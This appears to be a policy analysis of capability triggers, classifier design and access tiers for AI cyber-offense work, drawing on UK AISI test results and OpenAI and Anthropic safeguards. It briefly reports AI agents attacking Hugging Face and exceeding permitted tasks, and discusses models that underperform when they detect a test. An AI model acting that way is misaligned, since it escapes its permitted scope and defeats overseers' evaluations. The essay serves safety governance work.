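| Trigger on the 32-step attack | Reached by |
|---|---|
| Average of at least half the steps | Opus 4.6 |
| At least one complete run in ten | Mythos Preview in April |
| At least half the runs complete | The newer Mythos Preview in May |

The last trigger would have been too late for most purposes. An attacker whose agent succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five separate attempts. The middle trigger is safer, but with so few tests it depends on luck. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time, compared with 4% for thirty runs. Counting steps gives the earliest warning, though a model can complete many easy steps and still be unable to do the one that matters.

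Cooling Tower also shows that a trigger can be falsely reassuring. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first. UK AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at industrial attacks. A provider that had used this result to delay its rule would have had about a month to write it before the newer version finished the whole network.

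Tests can also understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run, so an attacker with a larger budget might get better results. On another set of cyber tasks, UK AISI raised a model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points by improving its instructions and tools. A provider should therefore test the model with at least the budget and tools that a serious attacker would have, and set its trigger below the level of capability that worries it.

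Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's longest individual tasks on every attempt, even with the lower token limit, so those tasks can't show when a later model surpasses it. Models can still score higher on the simulated networks, but nobody defends those networks. Staying hidden from a security team is the hardest part of the month-long exercise, so a provider can't use the simulated networks to decide when to switch on its rule for that exercise. UK AISI is building tests with active defences, which would suit that rule better.

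### What OpenAI had ready

OpenAI defined the Critical level well before it had a model that might reach it. In June 2025, it announced extra safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology, and in August 2026 it said it was applying the same principle to Astra. It then had to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

In early August, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had begun tightening security during Astra's development, with measures such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Acting on an uncertain result was sensible, because waiting for proof would have meant developing a possibly Critical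 model under weaker controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. OpenAI released Astra widely two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

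So the definition was ready, but OpenAI was still developing many of the controls. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

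The attack was a good reason to rewrite the framework, because it had exposed weaknesses that the company may not have foreseen. But a company that changes its rules just as a model becomes capable enough for them to apply may also be tempted to make them easier to meet. It could reduce that risk by publishing the old and new wording side by side and explaining each change.

The Critical level also did not specify who should get which kind of help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to restrict the strongest features to a small group of testers. OpenAI could have made at least part of that decision in 2025 by listing expert-level requests and choosing a tier for each.

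### What Anthropic had ready

Anthropic launched its cyber classifiers together with Fable 5, so it must have settled some of its rules beforehand. It published the detailed list of what the classifiers block only when it made the model available again in July 2026. The most forward-looking part is the rule against finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, because that rule can apply whether or not Fable 5 can find them.

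Anthropic plans to block high-risk work until it has better access controls, and then loosen the rule. But it has set no test or date for this, so a security company can't tell how close Anthropic is to meeting the condition, and Anthropic could postpone the change indefinitely without breaking its own rule.

Other parts look more like adjustments made along the way. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models and published an early draft of its jailbreak severity scale while people were already using the model. Anthropic may have prepared more in private than it published, so an outsider can't tell exactly how much it improvised.

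### Changes from October to December

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after further incidents with its agents. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, says the company resumed training in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet. Later that month, OpenAI published proposals for governments and argued that defenders have a limited time to use advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

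OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical on its release in November, up from High for its predecessor. It also tested the model in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. According to The Insider, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted task in less than 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. OpenAI still worries that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. That would weaken any trigger rule, because a model that underperformed in testing could cross the threshold unnoticed.

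OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release. Models stay in isolated environments during research, for example, while the protections for public release address large-scale misuse. The company can therefore apply a rule at several points instead of relying on a single test before release.

The latest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, goes beyond cybersecurity. It suggests that all developers use the same series of capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

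Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be a poor trigger for a rule about cyber requests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It may also miss gains from training aimed at one skill, so two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly at writing exploits.

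InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws on the pace of AI development. A delay only gives a provider more time to write rules for handling requests.

### Work that takes more than one expert

Linder and colleagues want their framework to cover requests at the level of well-resourced attackers, even if models can't yet work at that level. But the highest level on their scale, unlike on UK AISI's 2024 scale, is a single expert, so a request to find one flaw in a web browser gets the same rating as a request to run a year-long campaign against several governments.

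Reuters reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Of the flaws, 588 were previously unknown. At two weeks per exploit, one expert would need about 36 years to write them all. Writing one exploit and writing all 948 would both count as expert work on the four-level scale, although the second job needs a large team.

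The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. That is far beyond most individuals but affordable for a large criminal group. A provider could plan for this by adding two levels:

| Added level | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Several specialists working together for weeks or months | Stay hidden from a company's security team for a month |
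| State | Many teams, with secret intelligence or rare equipment | Disable several countries' power grids at the same time |

The month-long exercise would then move from expert to team level. This matters most for approved users, since a researcher with permission to study one flaw shouldn't automatically get help equal to the work of a hundred colleagues. For state-level requests, the rater should count only what the model would supply, such as the plan for an operation but not the spy it requires inside a power station.

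It will also be hard to tell from one request whether a user needs expert-level or team-level help, because a user can ask for 948 exploits one at a time. The provider would have to enforce the team level through limits on each account, such as a monthly cap on new exploits.

### Testing a classifier on answers that don't exist

Experts can write requests for work that no model can do yet, but they can't collect a model's answers to them. This leaves the provider with no realistic examples for training a classifier that reads the model's output. Such a classifier is valuable because it can catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question.

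Human work can fill part of the gap. For a rule about expert-level exploits, the provider could use exploits that people have written and published. For the month-long exercise, it could use reports and commands from real exercises, with the clients' permission. But an agent may work differently from a person. Its record might contain thousands of small commands, and a classifier trained on neat human reports might not recognise their combined purpose.

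A provider could also wait for the first model that can do the work and test the classifier on that model's answers before release. The model would have to run with its refusals turned off, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, so the test would need strong isolation. The provider would also need enough time after the test to retrain the classifier before the planned release. OpenAI released Astra only two days after announcing that the model was Critical, although it had been preparing for several weeks.

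Until it has real answers, the provider should treat the request classifier as its main protection and say openly that it hasn't tested the other protection.

### Easier requests nearby

A rule written early is likely to be broad because nobody knows exactly what the dangerous requests will look like. A rule meant to block help with month-long intrusions might also block a question about how long intruders usually go unnoticed. OpenAI had a finished model to test Astra's safeguards on, and still warned that they might mistake legitimate activity for misuse.

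Wrongful refusals are hardest to justify before the model can do the restricted work, because they protect almost nobody. The provider can limit them by listing requests that resemble restricted ones but that it intends to allow, and checking at every review how many the classifier blocks. If it blocks more than, say, 2%, the provider could go back to recording matches without blocking until it has fixed the problem.

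The provider should also avoid training refusals into the model itself too early. It can loosen a separate classifier in a day, but in OpenAI's August test of its security models, removing the outside filters had little effect when a model had learned to refuse.

### When expert work becomes ordinary

A rule can also stop serving its purpose. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, they will match Astra's September abilities between January and April 2027, and providers should plan for that. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers already feel at a disadvantage because the limits on OpenAI's access programme for defenders don't affect attackers who use open-weight models.

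The complexity rating stays at "expert" however many models can do the job, so the provider can't tell from it when a restriction is out of date. The rule therefore needs a trigger for loosening as well as one for tightening. The simplest is to run the original test on the best open-weight models at each review. If one passes, the provider reconsiders the restriction, starting with the help that defenders ask for most.

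Passing the test shouldn't automatically remove every restriction. In the example, the provider might stop asking for proof of identity before helping someone plan a month-long exercise, because anyone could get the same plan elsewhere. It should still ask for proof that the user owns the network before letting an agent break into it.
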